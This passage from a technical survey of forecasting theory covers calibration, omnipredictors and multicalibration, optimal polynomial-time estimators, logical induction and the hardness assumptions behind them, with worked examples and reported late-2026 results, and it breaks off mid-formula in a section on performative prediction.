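The law is consistent with the barometer example, although the two forecasters disagree and both are calibrated. The one without a barometer says 0.5 every day, and his neighbour says 0.8 or 0.2. The law applies only to forecasters who succeed, meaning that no rival can achieve a much lower total loss, even one who hears both forecasts. The forecaster without a barometer doesn't succeed, because the average of the two forecasts has an expected Brier loss of 0.1825, compared with 0.25 for his own. *Leading strategies in competitive on-line prediction* distinguishes this kind of success from making statements about the world that survive attempts to refute them, and proves versions of the law that connect the two.

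Two predictors can agree without being right, as when two people without barometers both say 0.5 every day. The law also doesn't ensure that universal mixtures agree. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of Levin's mixtures, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. On such a sequence, a sceptic who combined the two forecasts would get far ahead of at least one of them. That sceptic must lie outside Levin's class, because both mixtures are nearly as good as every predictor in it.

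## Predictors that serve many losses (omniprediction)

The Bayes-optimal predictor, p*, would serve every user, but in general nobody can learn it from a limited number of cases. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) therefore sets the weaker goal of finding a single predictor that does nearly as well as the best rule in a chosen comparison class, under every loss in a chosen family.

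Let C be the comparison class, whose rules c each choose an action c(x) from the information x. A predictor p is an omnipredictor with error ε if, for every loss ℓ in the family, there is an adjustment k such that

E[ℓ(k(p(x)), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(c(x), y)] + ε for every rule c in C.

The adjustment depends on the loss but uses no further data. It is usually the Bayes act for the forecast, or very close to it. The requirement is demanding because the best competing rule may differ for each loss.

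A single rule from C often can't serve every user. Suppose x is two positive measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the event has probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). A user with a threshold of 0.2 should act when x₁ is more than a quarter of x₂, and a user with a threshold of 0.6 should act when x₁ is more than one and a half times x₂. Each can separate the cases with a straight line, but they need different lines, and neither can work out their line from the other's. An omnipredictor for straight-line rules therefore can't be one of those rules.

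### Being right within groups

Gopalan and colleagues build omnipredictors from a condition that Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had introduced in 2018 as a standard of fairness. A predictor is multiaccurate for a class of tests if its errors are nearly uncorrelated with every test c in the class:

E[c(x)(y − p(x))] ≈ 0.

If c is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, multiaccuracy means that the average forecast in the group matches the frequency of the event there. Multicalibration requires this match separately for each forecast value v, among the members of the group who receive that forecast. When a multicalibrated predictor forecasts 0.3, the event therefore happens about 30 per cent of the time in every group. Calibrated multiaccuracy combines multiaccuracy with ordinary calibration and is intermediate in strength.

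Suppose half of a district's orchards lie in a valley, where frost comes on 70 per cent of nights, and half on a hill, where it comes on 10 per cent. Two growers have thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6, and each can heat any fraction a of an orchard. A grower with threshold θ loses θa on a night without frost and (1 − θ)(1 − a) on a night with frost. The comparison class consists of rules that choose one fraction for the valley and one for the hill. For both growers, the best of these rules heats everything in the valley and nothing on the hill. Its average loss is 0.07 for the grower with threshold 0.2 and 0.11 for the other.

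| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Right on average in each group? | Loss for θ = 0.2 | Loss for θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 everywhere | Yes | No | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0 or 1 at random, with 1 having a chance of 0.7 in the valley and 0.1 on the hill | No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 in the valley, 0.1 on the hill | Yes | Yes | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Only the third predictor matches the best rule for both growers, but it may still be far from p*. If the wind determined exactly which nights had frost, someone who measured the wind could avoid all losses, but no rule in the comparison class uses the wind.

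### From multicalibration to every convex loss

Gopalan and colleagues prove that a predictor that is multicalibrated for C is an omnipredictor for all losses that are convex in the action and Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the action changes the loss only slightly. The growers' losses have both properties. The proof starts with all the cases that received a forecast of v, and any rule c.

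1. Replace c's actions with two averages, one over the cases in which the event happened and one over the cases in which it didn't. Under a convex loss, an average action never loses more than the separate actions do on average, so this can only reduce c's loss. (No real rule could act this way without knowing the outcomes, but the proof only needs a lower limit on c's loss.)
2. Among these cases c(x) is nearly uncorrelated with y, so the two averages are nearly equal. Replace both with c's average over all the cases. Because the loss is Lipschitz, it barely changes.
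3. The rule now takes the same action in every case. Since the event happens in a fraction v of them, no single action has a lower expected loss than the Bayes act for v, which is what a user of the predictor chooses.

Averaging over all the forecasts completes the proof. The predictor doesn't depend on the loss, so the same one works for every loss in the family. Gopalan and colleagues show that it also competes with weighted sums of a few rules in C.

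The guarantee can fail for other losses and for slightly larger classes. Suppose a dial reads 0 half the time, and −1 and 1 a quarter of the time each, and the event happens exactly when the dial doesn't read 0. The reading is uncorrelated with the event, so a constant forecast of 0.5 is multicalibrated for the rule that repeats the reading. Under the loss |y − |a||, which ignores the sign of the action a and isn't convex, that rule has zero loss, while any fixed action has an average loss of at least 0.5. The guarantee also fails for absolute error, which is convex, if we add to the class the rule that outputs 1 when the reading is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The added rule has an average error of 0.25, while the constant forecast can't do better than 0.5.

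### Comparing real and simulated outcomes

In 2023 Gopalan and others published a different argument, which doesn't require convex losses. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) points out that this argument also replaces multicalibration with the weaker combination of calibration and multiaccuracy.

In the argument, we keep each x but replace the real outcome with a simulated one, which is 1 with probability p(x). The forecasts are the true probabilities of the simulated outcomes, so someone who acts on them does at least as well as any rule, under any loss. If the difference between that person's loss and a rule's loss is nearly the same for real outcomes, then acting on the forecasts nearly matches or beats the rule in reality too. A predictor has loss outcome indistinguishability if this difference changes by at most a small amount, α, between simulated and real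 outcomes, for every loss in the family and every rule in C.

It is enough that neither of the two losses changes much. Because y is 0 or 1, the loss from an action a is

ℓ(a, 0) + yΔ(a), where Δ(a) = ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0).

Switching from simulated to real outcomes therefore changes the expected loss by E[Δ(a)(y − p(x))]. If a is the Bayes act for the forecast, Δ(a) depends only on the forecast, and calibration makes this expectation zero. If a is c(x), multiaccuracy for the test Δ(c(x)) makes it zero. Under the Brier loss, Δ(a) is 1 − 2a, so testing c and a constant is enough. Other losses need other tests. For the loss that ignored signs, the test is 1 − 2|a|, which the constant forecast of 0.5 fails.

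Each of the two failed predictors in the orchard example violates one of the conditions. If frost followed the forecast of 0.4 everywhere, it would be as common on the hill as in the valley. Heating only the valley would then cost the grower with the threshold of 0.2 an average of 0.22, but it actually costs 0.07. With the random forecasts of 0 and 1, simulated outcomes always match the forecast, so following the forecasts seems to cost nothing when it actually costs 0.15.

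A multiaccurate predictor can be no better than a guess. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating*, give an example that works like this. Someone tosses a hundred fair coins, and the task is to predict whether the last one lands heads. The comparison rules may use only the total number of heads, so they can't distinguish the last coin from the first. A predictor that outputs 1 if the first coin lands heads and 0 otherwise is therefore perfectly multiaccurate, but it is right only half the time and has a Brier loss of 0.5. The best comparison rule forecasts the share of heads and has a loss of 0.2475.

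An average of ten such predictors, each based on a different one of the first 99 coins, has a loss of 0.275. Averaging keeps the predictor multiaccurate and removes most of its calibration error. Casacuberta and colleagues turn this into a general method that learns omnipredictors by repeatedly calling an algorithm that can only find multiaccurate predictors. Plain averaging isn't always enough, so they require each new predictor to be multiaccurate among cases with roughly the same running average.

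### Omnipredictors that are wrong on average

Calibration and multiaccuracy together are sufficient for omniprediction, but *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* proves that neither is necessary. In an example from Casacuberta and colleagues, the event happens when several fair coins show an odd number of heads, and each comparison rule looks at only one coin. One coin gives no information about whether the number of heads is odd, so a constant forecast of 0.5 is multicalibrated and therefore a perfect omnipredictor for convex, Lipschitz losses.

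Another predictor outputs 1 when the number of heads is odd and 0.5 when it is even. By the betweenness condition, it dominates the constant forecast, so it is also a perfect omnipredictor. Its average forecast is 0.75, but the event happens only half the time. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that whenever the outcome is a yes-or-no function of x that no rule in the class can predict much better than chance, some omnipredictor is wrong on average by at least 0.25.

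Loss outcome indistinguishability rules this predictor out. Always forecasting 0 gives a Brier loss of 0.5 with real outcomes and 0.75 with simulated ones. The predictor's own loss is 0.125 with both, so the gap between the two losses is 0.25 larger with simulated outcomes. In general, Casacuberta and colleagues show that loss outcome indistinguishability requires both calibration and multiaccuracy, in the forms relevant to the losses concerned.

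Their proof uses a neutral action, which has the same loss whatever happens, such as a forecast of 0.5 under the Brier loss. Suppose C includes the rule that always takes this action, and the difference between each rule's loss and the predictor's loss changes by at most α when simulated outcomes replace real ones. The neutral rule's loss doesn't change, so the predictor's loss changes by at most α, which gives the calibration condition. Every other rule's loss can then change by at most 2α, which gives the multiaccuracy condition. Most common losses have a neutral action, and adding an amount that depends only on the outcome can give one to the rest.

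Calibration and multiaccuracy therefore can't characterise the predictors that serve a family of users well, because some predictors that fail these conditions are just as useful. The conditions do let users tell from the forecasts how well they will do. In the example, a user with a threshold of 0.4 acts every time. If he believes the forecasts, he expects an average loss of 0.1, but his real loss is 0.2. The omniprediction guarantee still holds for him, because no comparison rule would have given him a lower loss.

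Okoroafor and colleagues cite a proof that, for convex losses, a stronger version of omniprediction is equivalent to multicalibration. In this version, the competitor can use a different rule from C for each value of the forecast.

Omniprediction also doesn't rank predictors. The constant forecast, the predictor that outputs 0.5 or 1, and p* are all perfect omnipredictors in this example, with Brier losses of 0.25, 0.125 and 0. The guarantee only sets a minimum standard, which is low when the class contains only weak rules.

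### What it costs to learn one

Okoroafor and colleagues report that the first omnipredictors needed a number of sample cases that grew like 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε would multiply the number of cases by about a thousand. They reduced the rate to about d/ε², where d measures the complexity of the tests that the losses and rules require. Learning a good rule for a single loss also takes a number of cases that grows like 1/ε², so serving many losses requires little extra data.

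They achieve this by weakening calibration to what they call proper calibration. For every threshold θ, the errors y − p(x) must nearly cancel among the forecasts above θ and among the rest. Suppose a predictor uses 100 forecast values equally often that are alternately 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low. Its expected calibration error is 0.1, but the errors above any threshold contribute at most 0.001 to the overall average. Proper calibration is enough because every proper loss is a mixture of threshold losses, and a threshold only divides the forecasts into two sets.

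The method first solves the harder problem of predicting an arbitrary sequence. Each day the learner gives more weight to the conditions she has violated most. She then picks at random between two neighbouring forecasts whose weighted errors nearly cancel, as in forecast hedging. Against N rules, her regret after T days is about √(T log N) for all Lipschitz losses at once, which nearly matches the best possible regret for a single loss. To predict new cases from a fixed source, she picks at random one of the predictors she used on the sequence.

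The resulting predictor is random, so two identical patients may get different forecasts. Fixing the random choices in advance can destroy calibration. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives an example with only two possible values of x. We can think of them as clear nights, which always bring frost, and cloudy nights, which never do, with both equally common. On clear nights a predictor says 2/3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 1/3, and on cloudy nights it does the reverse. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but if we fix one of the two numbers for each kind of night, the expected calibration error is at least 1/6.

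If every value of x is rare, fixing the choices does little harm because the errors average out. If a value is very common, the learner can estimate its frequency directly. Values in between are harder. Noarov and Roth calculate a confidence interval for the frequency at each x and allow only forecasts near that interval, so the choices become less random as x becomes more common. The resulting deterministic omnipredictors need about as many cases as random ones. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) notes that Isaac Gibbs and Ryan Tibshirani had already reached this rate for proper losses.

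*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) then showed that randomness does help with the intermediate condition. The table compares the rates for a moderate number of tests, up to constants and logarithmic factors, with calibration measured by expected calibration error.

| Goal | Cases grow like | Relative size at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Omniprediction, random or deterministic | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
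| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random | 1/ε^(5/2) | 100,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic | 1/ε^(8/3) | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration, random or deterministic | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |

The complexity of loss outcome indistinguishability can also be as low as about 1/ε², even though it requires calibration and multiaccuracy. Casacuberta and colleagues explain that proper calibration is enough to meet the calibration requirement, and that the gap in the table appears because expected calibration error is a stricter measure.

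The number of cases needed rises steeply when there are more than two possible outcomes. The method in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) needs about 1/ε^(k+1) cases for k outcomes. At ε = 0.1, this is about a million for five outcomes and a hundred billion for ten. Hu and colleagues add that the number must grow exponentially in k for any method that works through calibration and multiaccuracy.

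Stronger assumptions can avoid this growth in the exponent. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed number of outcomes, and under a certain condition on the features in x, the number of cases need only grow like 1/ε². It also shows that for yes-or-no outcomes, linear comparison rules and a family of losses suited to them, a very simple omnipredictor can match the best rule for every loss exactly if the distribution of cases is known. This predictor takes one weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability with a single nondecreasing curve.

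### When the family of losses is too large

One predictor can serve all bounded proper losses when cases come from a fixed source. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) proves that this is impossible for arbitrary sequences, even with only two comparison rules. The two rules forecast x and x + 1/4, where x is a number between 0 and 3/4 that the learner sees each day.

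Suppose fair coin tosses decide the outcomes, and an opponent chooses each day's x by repeatedly halving an interval. After a 1 he moves to the lower half, and after a 0 to the upper half. The intervals shrink to a number θ that is below every x followed by a 1 and above every x followed by a 0. A user with threshold θ who followed the first rule would never have made a mistake, and neither would a user with threshold θ + 1/4 who followed the second.

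Each day, the learner can protect the first user by copying x or the second by copying x + 1/4, but not both. Once the interval is small, a user she leaves unprotected is wrong half the time, so on average at least one of them is wrong on about a quarter of all days or more. Liu and colleagues use this idea to prove that some bounded proper loss gives the learner an expected regret of at least T/12.

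In this argument, the loss that matters depends on how the coins fell, so the learner can't prepare for it. Mixable losses pose a milder form of the same difficulty. For a finite list of mixable proper losses, Chernov and Vovk's bound on regret doesn't grow with time. For all such losses together, Liu and colleagues show that the best possible bound grows like the cube root of T. A rule that forecasts slightly too high can win by luck in periods when the event happens unusually often, and someone who chooses the loss afterwards can put extra weight on the thresholds where that luck mattered.

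| Family of losses | Regret grows like | Relative size at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A finite list of mixable proper losses | does not grow | 1 |
| All mixable proper losses | T^(1/3) | 100 |
| All Lipschitz losses with the same limit on their slope | √T | 1,000 |
| All bounded proper losses | T | at least 83,000 |

The table omits logarithmic factors and, except in the last row, constants. Liu and colleagues also give a single method that achieves the first three rates together, so a learner can protect users with other losses and still have small regret under the Brier and logarithmic losses. The impossibility in the last row depends on the comparison class as well as the losses. If the only competitors are constant forecasts, a learner can achieve low U-calibration error, which means low regret under every bounded proper loss.

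### Predictors that are only nearly calibrated

No user can gain by adjusting perfectly calibrated forecasts, so a perfectly calibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for the class of all such adjustments. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of this guarantee holds when the predictor is only close to calibrated.

The smooth calibration error measures how close a predictor is to being calibrated. It is the largest value of E[ψ(p(x))(y − p(x))] over all functions ψ with values and slopes between −1 and 1. Unlike the expected calibration error, it can't jump when forecasts barely change, and analysts can estimate it efficiently from data. It is also within a factor of two of the smallest distance to calibration that is compatible with the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes.

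Users can still make bad decisions when a predictor's smooth calibration error is small. Suppose again that it rains on half of all days. One forecaster says 0.501 on rainy days and 0.499 on dry days, and a second says the reverse. Both have a smooth calibration error below 0.001, but someone who bets on rain whenever the forecast is at least 0.5 wins every bet using the first forecaster's numbers and loses every bet using the second's. That person would win every bet by first subtracting the second forecaster's numbers from 1.

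The remedy is to add random noise to each forecast before using it, drawn evenly from between −σ and σ. If the smooth calibration error is s, no adjustment of the noisy forecasts can reduce a user's expected loss by more than a constant times

σ + s/σ,

whichever bounded proper loss the user has. Setting σ to √s makes this a constant times √s. In the example, noise with σ = 0.05 means that bets based on the second forecaster lose 51 per cent of the time instead of always. But bets based on the first forecaster now lose 49 per cent of the time, when without noise they never lost. The noise protects users from tiny differences between forecasts that might mislead them, and it also hides differences that would have helped them. Gopalan and colleagues show that the comparison has to be with noisy forecasts too, because no such guarantee holds against adjustments of the original ones.

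### Every group as well as every loss

An omnipredictor's guarantee covers only average loss over all cases, so the predictor may do badly on a small group. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and a group makes up 1 per cent of cases, an overall error of 0.01 allows the maximum loss on every case in that group. In 2026, Sivaraman Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed panprediction, which extends the guarantee to every group in a chosen collection. For each group and loss, the predictor must do nearly as well as the rule in C that is best for that group.

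Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues had already obtained a guarantee of this kind for convex losses in 2021. They multiply each rule by an indicator that is 1 inside the group and 0 outside, and require multicalibration for all the products. With 20 groups and 1,000 rules there are 20,000 products to test, but the number of cases needed depends on the logarithm of the number of tests, which is 6.9 for 1,000 tests and only 9.9 for 20,000. Noarov and Roth show that deterministic predictors can achieve panprediction with about as few cases as randomized ones.

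Small groups still require a lot of data because the learner has to see enough of their members. To observe 10,000 cases from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, she needs about a million cases in all, unless she can sample the group separately.

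## The best predictor under limited computation

Sometimes a forecaster has all the information she needs but not enough time to use it. Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagine that a friend sees a car with the number plate 7614829 and bets you, at odds of 10 to 1 in your favour, that the number isn't prime. The number determines the answer, so the Bayes-optimal forecast, p*, is 0 or 1, but few people can work out which in their heads. About 6 per cent of whole numbers near this size are prime, and it is easy to check that this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Ruling those out multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to about 22 per cent. The bet is worth taking if the chance is above 1 in 11, so you take it. The number is 271 × 28,099, so you lose, but someone who accepted many such bets would make money.

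Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow the 22 per cent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why, using as an example the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and a statement can't be less probable than one that implies it. A perfectly coherent forecaster must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. But if nobody can compute a digit, such as the 10^100th, a sensible person would give about a 10 per cent chance that it is a 7.

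### Optimal estimators

Kosoy and Appel define the best forecast for a whole family of questions, not for one question alone. For each size k there is a probability distribution over questions x, such as "is this k-digit number prime?", and each question has a fixed answer f(x), which is 0 or 1. A predictor is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of k, up to a constant factor. An efficient predictor P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every efficient rival Q,

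E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where ε is negligible: as k grows, it eventually falls below 1/k^d for every d. The definition has to allow some excess, because a rival's program can always include the answers to a few questions.

In one example, the optimal estimator is the constant 1/2. A one-way function F is easy to compute, but no efficient program can find x from F(x) more than a negligible share of the time. Suppose F never gives two inputs the same output. The task is to predict, from F(x) and a random string of bits r, whether the number of places where x and r both have a 1 is odd. F(x) determines x, so F(x) and r determine the answer. But by a theorem of Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin, no efficient program guesses it correctly noticeably more than half the time.

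Therefore, no efficient predictor has a Brier loss noticeably below 1/4. If one had a loss of 1/4 − δ, we could guess "yes" with a probability equal to its forecast. The chance of a wrong guess would be the forecast's average absolute error, which is at most √(1/4 − δ) and so at most 1/2 − δ, contradicting the theorem.

If the questions contained x instead of F(x), anyone could work out the answers and get a loss of zero. Yet x and F(x) carry the same information, so neither is better than the other in Blackwell's theory of experiments. For a forecaster with limited time, the form of the information also matters.

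### Error spaces and advice

The error ε need not be negligible. Kosoy and Appel allow it to come from any error space, which they call a fall space. A fall space is a collection of bounded functions that contains the sum of any two members, every function smaller than a member, and at least one function of the form 2^(−h(k)), where h is a polynomial. The negligible functions form one fall space, and the functions bounded by a constant multiple of 1/k form another. A larger error space makes optimal estimators easier to find but weakens the guarantee.

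Quasi-optimality is a weaker standard, which only requires ε to shrink to zero, however slowly. Suppose the sizes of the questions about F are drawn evenly from 1 to k. Reversing F by brute force at size i takes about 2^i steps, so a program with k³ steps can answer every question up to size 3 log₂ k. For k = 1,000, that covers 30 of the 1,000 sizes and lowers the Brier loss by 0.0075 compared with always predicting 1/2. A program with k⁴ steps can cover 40 sizes. These gains aren't negligible, and this family has no optimal estimator. But the gains shrink to zero as k grows, and always predicting 1/2 is quasi-optimal if F is sufficiently hard to reverse.

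In many of the theorems, programs also receive an advice string, a short text that depends on k but not on the question. We can think of it as the result of a long calculation done once in advance, although some advice strings are impossible to compute. Allowing more advice makes more estimators available, but it also strengthens the programs they are compared with. The best outcome is an estimator that uses no advice and still does as well as programs that use it.

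### Tests instead of losses

A second definition doesn't mention squared error. It requires the estimator's errors to be nearly uncorrelated with every efficient test S, where S has bounded values and may depend on both the question and the estimate:

|E[(P(x) − f(x)) · S(x, P(x))]| ≤ ε(k).

This resembles multicalibration, with all efficient programs as the tests. An estimator that passes every test is optimal in the first sense, because any rival's loss can be written as

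E[(Q − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] + E[(Q − P)²] + 2E[(Q − P)(P − f)].

The middle term is never negative, and the last term is close to zero because the difference Q − P is an efficient test.

The converse holds with a weaker bound. Suppose a test S takes values between −1 and 1, and its product with P's error averages c. Then the rival P − cS has a loss at least c² lower than P's. If no rival can lower the loss by more than ε, c is at most √ε in absolute value, so an ε of 0.01 allows a correlation of 0.1. Computing the rival also requires the sign and rough size of c, which take about five bits of advice if we ignore correlations below one in a million. With that much advice, the two definitions agree when ε only has to be negligible, or only has to shrink to zero, because square roots of such functions have the same property. If the error space is the multiples of 1/k, the converse guarantees only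 multiples of 1/√k.

The test condition removes most of the dependence on squared error. The comparison of real and simulated outcomes from the theory of omnipredictors works here because, for any bounded loss that is efficient to compute, the tests include every correlation that has to be small. A user with such a loss who takes the Bayes act for P(x) therefore does nearly as well as with any efficient rule, even if the user has a sharp threshold.

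The argument doesn't cover the logarithmic loss, which is unbounded. Kosoy and Appel point out that an optimal estimator may occasionally output 0 when the answer is yes. They defend squared error as the only scoring rule that is proper for expected values in general as well as for probabilities. That is wrong, because every Bregman loss has this property by Savage's theorem, but the choice of loss matters little once an estimator passes every test.

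Two estimators that pass every test must also nearly agree. Their difference, P₁ − P₂, is a test for both, and subtracting one condition from the other shows that E[(P₁ − P₂)²] is at most 2ε. This is a computational counterpart of Jeffreys's law.

### Which laws of probability survive

Optimal estimators are approximately calibrated, given enough advice. If a share α of the questions receive estimates between a and b, the frequency of "yes" among them lies between a − √(ε/α) and b + √(ε/α). With ε = 0.0001, the margin √(ε/α) is 0.02 if a quarter of the questions receive estimates in that range, and 0.1 if one in a hundred do.

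Other laws follow from the test condition:

- **Addition.** If two properties can't both hold, the sum of their estimators is an optimal estimator for "one or the other".
- **Conditioning.** Dividing the estimator for "L and M" by the estimator for M gives one for L among the questions where M holds. The permitted error grows in inverse proportion to the frequency of M, so it is 50 times as large if M holds for one question in 50.
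- **Multiplication.** Suppose a question asks about two numbers drawn independently. The product of the separate estimators is optimal for "both", provided that efficient programs can generate the first numbers, and the second numbers together with their answers. Learning the second answer is then no help with the first, because a forecaster could have produced equivalent examples herself.

These laws hold on average over a family of questions, but for a single question, two estimates might sum to more than 1. The estimators can also give meaningful probabilities conditional on a false statement. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that this works only while the forecaster lacks the computing power to discover that the statement is false.

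### When an optimal estimator exists

The digits of π show how an optimal estimator can fail to exist. Suppose the only question of size k is whether the 10^k-th digit is a 7. "Always yes" and "always no" are both efficient predictors, and at each size one of them has no loss. An optimal estimator must therefore have almost no loss at any size, so it must in effect compute the digits. If no efficient program can do that, there is no optimal estimator without advice. A constant estimate of 10 per cent is not optimal here, and can be optimal only if each size has many questions, such as whether the digits at random positions are 7s.

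Every family of questions has an optimal estimator if the estimator gets about log k bits of advice and the error space is suitably large. For each size and time limit, the advice is the short program with the lowest expected squared error. The harder part of the proof is showing that extra time seldom helps much. Suppose we repeatedly square the time limit, from 10 steps to 100, then to 10,000. The best achievable loss starts at 1/4 or less and never rises, so fewer than 25 of these squarings can lower it by more than 0.01. The estimator is therefore close to optimal for most time limits on this scale, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for any particular one. It also gives no way to find the advice.

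A second theorem removes the need for advice when an efficient program can generate random questions together with their answers, for example by multiplying two primes to create a factoring problem. The estimator tries every short program on a sample of solved questions, picks the one with the lowest squared error, and applies it to the new question. If each program can run for a million steps per question, the estimator tests roughly a million 20-bit programs on 400 sample questions, which takes up to about 4 × 10^14 steps. This is still polynomial time, but a 20-bit program can do very little.

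### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Many mathematical questions don't belong to a natural family. Garrabrant and colleagues assign a probability to every statement in a formal language and revise the probabilities each day, while a slow process lists theorems. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. One of their examples of a well-supported conjecture without a proof was the Riemann hypothesis. According to Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof in November 2026, found with the help of the AI model Claude, and a share in the hypothesis would have paid out then.

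A trader is a strategy, generated by a polynomial-time program, for buying and selling shares. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible profits grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader can exploit. This criterion doesn't require a loss function or a distribution over questions.

Suppose the price of a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" stays at 5 cents as n grows. A trader who keeps buying these shares, and waits for old bets to pay before placing too many new ones, receives about 10 cents for every 5 cents spent. Since no trader can profit forever, the price must approach 10 cents, unless an efficient program can predict the digits better. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) argues more generally that if prices never reflected a pattern that an efficient program can identify, some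 trader could profit from the pattern.

The construction resembles defensive forecasting. For any trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. Garrabrant and colleagues combine a growing list of traders into one and choose prices that leave it with almost nothing to gain. They prove that the resulting probabilities become coherent in the limit, are calibrated in the long run, and eventually do at least as well as Solomonoff's mixture.

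The criterion allows traders to make any finite profit, so the prices could be nonsense for the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical and that its known rates of convergence are poor. The algorithm is computable but, unlike the traders it withstands, not efficient. An optimal estimator, by contrast, works within the same kind of time limit as its rivals. No computable method can have every property we might want. If its probabilities become coherent in the limit, it can't also become certain of every universal claim whose instances are all true.

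### Efficient prediction of sequences

Solomonoff's mixture predicts sequences from any computable source, but no program can calculate it. Hirahara and Nanashima's *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (2025) looks for an efficient counterpart. In its setting, an unknown randomised program of s bits produces a sequence of symbols within t steps. The predictor is given the symbols so far and must generate the next one. At a fraction 1 − δ of the positions, the probability of every event must be within ε of its true value.

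They prove that this is possible in time polynomial in t if an efficient program can approximate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time. Suppose s is 1,000, ε and δ are both 0.1, and each symbol is one bit. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their fastest method needs a sequence of about 10^14 symbols. Another method needs only a million symbols, but its running time is t raised to a power proportional to 1/δ. Even a predictor with unlimited time needs about 110,000 symbols.

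A further result needs no unproved assumption. The predictor works like this:

1. Divide the sequence so far into blocks of, say, 10 bits.
2. Run randomly chosen programs for a limited time, giving each one all the completed blocks as input.
3. When a program's output begins with the bits already seen in the current block, predict the bit that comes next in that output.

Since a block has only 10 bits, finding a match takes about a thousand attempts, multiplied by a constant. The method works if the source is compressible block by block, meaning that efficient programs that can read the earlier blocks can encode each new block, on average, in barely more bits than the source's randomness requires. The excess length is the predictor's excess logarithmic loss, so a small excess means accurate forecasts. Hirahara and Nanashima also prove that if some efficient program predicts a source to every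 fixed accuracy, the source is compressible in this way. Their algorithm is optimal in the sense that it then predicts the source too.

The guarantee holds for any fixed error bound, but not for one that shrinks as the sequence grows. The time limit in step 2 has to suit the source, and the theorem doesn't show how to find a suitable limit. Hirahara and Nanashima add that the hidden constant may make the algorithm too slow to use.

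### The hardness assumptions in late 2026

The example in which 1/2 is optimal assumes that one-way functions exist. If Kolmogorov complexity could be approximated efficiently, they would not exist, so at most one of the two assumptions is true. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) describes Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass's proof that one-way functions exist if and only if a version of time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute, in a specific sense.

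Neither assumption had been settled by the end of November 2026. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P is different from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Axios reported on 29 November that whether P equals NP was still an open question. If P equals NP, one-way functions do not exist and Hirahara and Nanashima's assumption holds. The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo named this possibility Algorithmica, and it is one of five described in Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022).

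NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have published AI-generated proofs against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim about how long certain problems take to solve. The proofs include versions in Lean, a system for formally checking mathematical arguments. NDTV adds that the result doesn't directly break existing encryption. One-way functions require only that no polynomial-time program can reverse them, and the refutation doesn't provide such a program. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that Google published a new factoring algorithm of theoretical interest in late November, but that nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical attack on RSA, a widely used encryption system.

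On 30 November, Anthropic released a faster quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind newer encryption standards. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that the algorithm beats earlier methods only for keys much larger than those in use. The rival predictors in Kosoy and Appel's example run on ordinary computers, so a quantum attack would not affect it. Even a fast attack by an ordinary computer would rule out only the functions it could reverse, and the example needs just one function that the attack can't reverse.

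## Forecasts that change what they forecast

The comparisons so far assume that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. This assumption is safe for frost, but not for traffic, elections or banks. If a traffic service says a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it. If a newspaper says a bank is in trouble, depositors may withdraw their money and make the report true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself.

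Suppose a newspaper announces a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and its readers' reactions make the true probability g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. Only p = 0.4 proves true once announced. But the expected Brier loss of announcing p is

g(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − g(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.1p,

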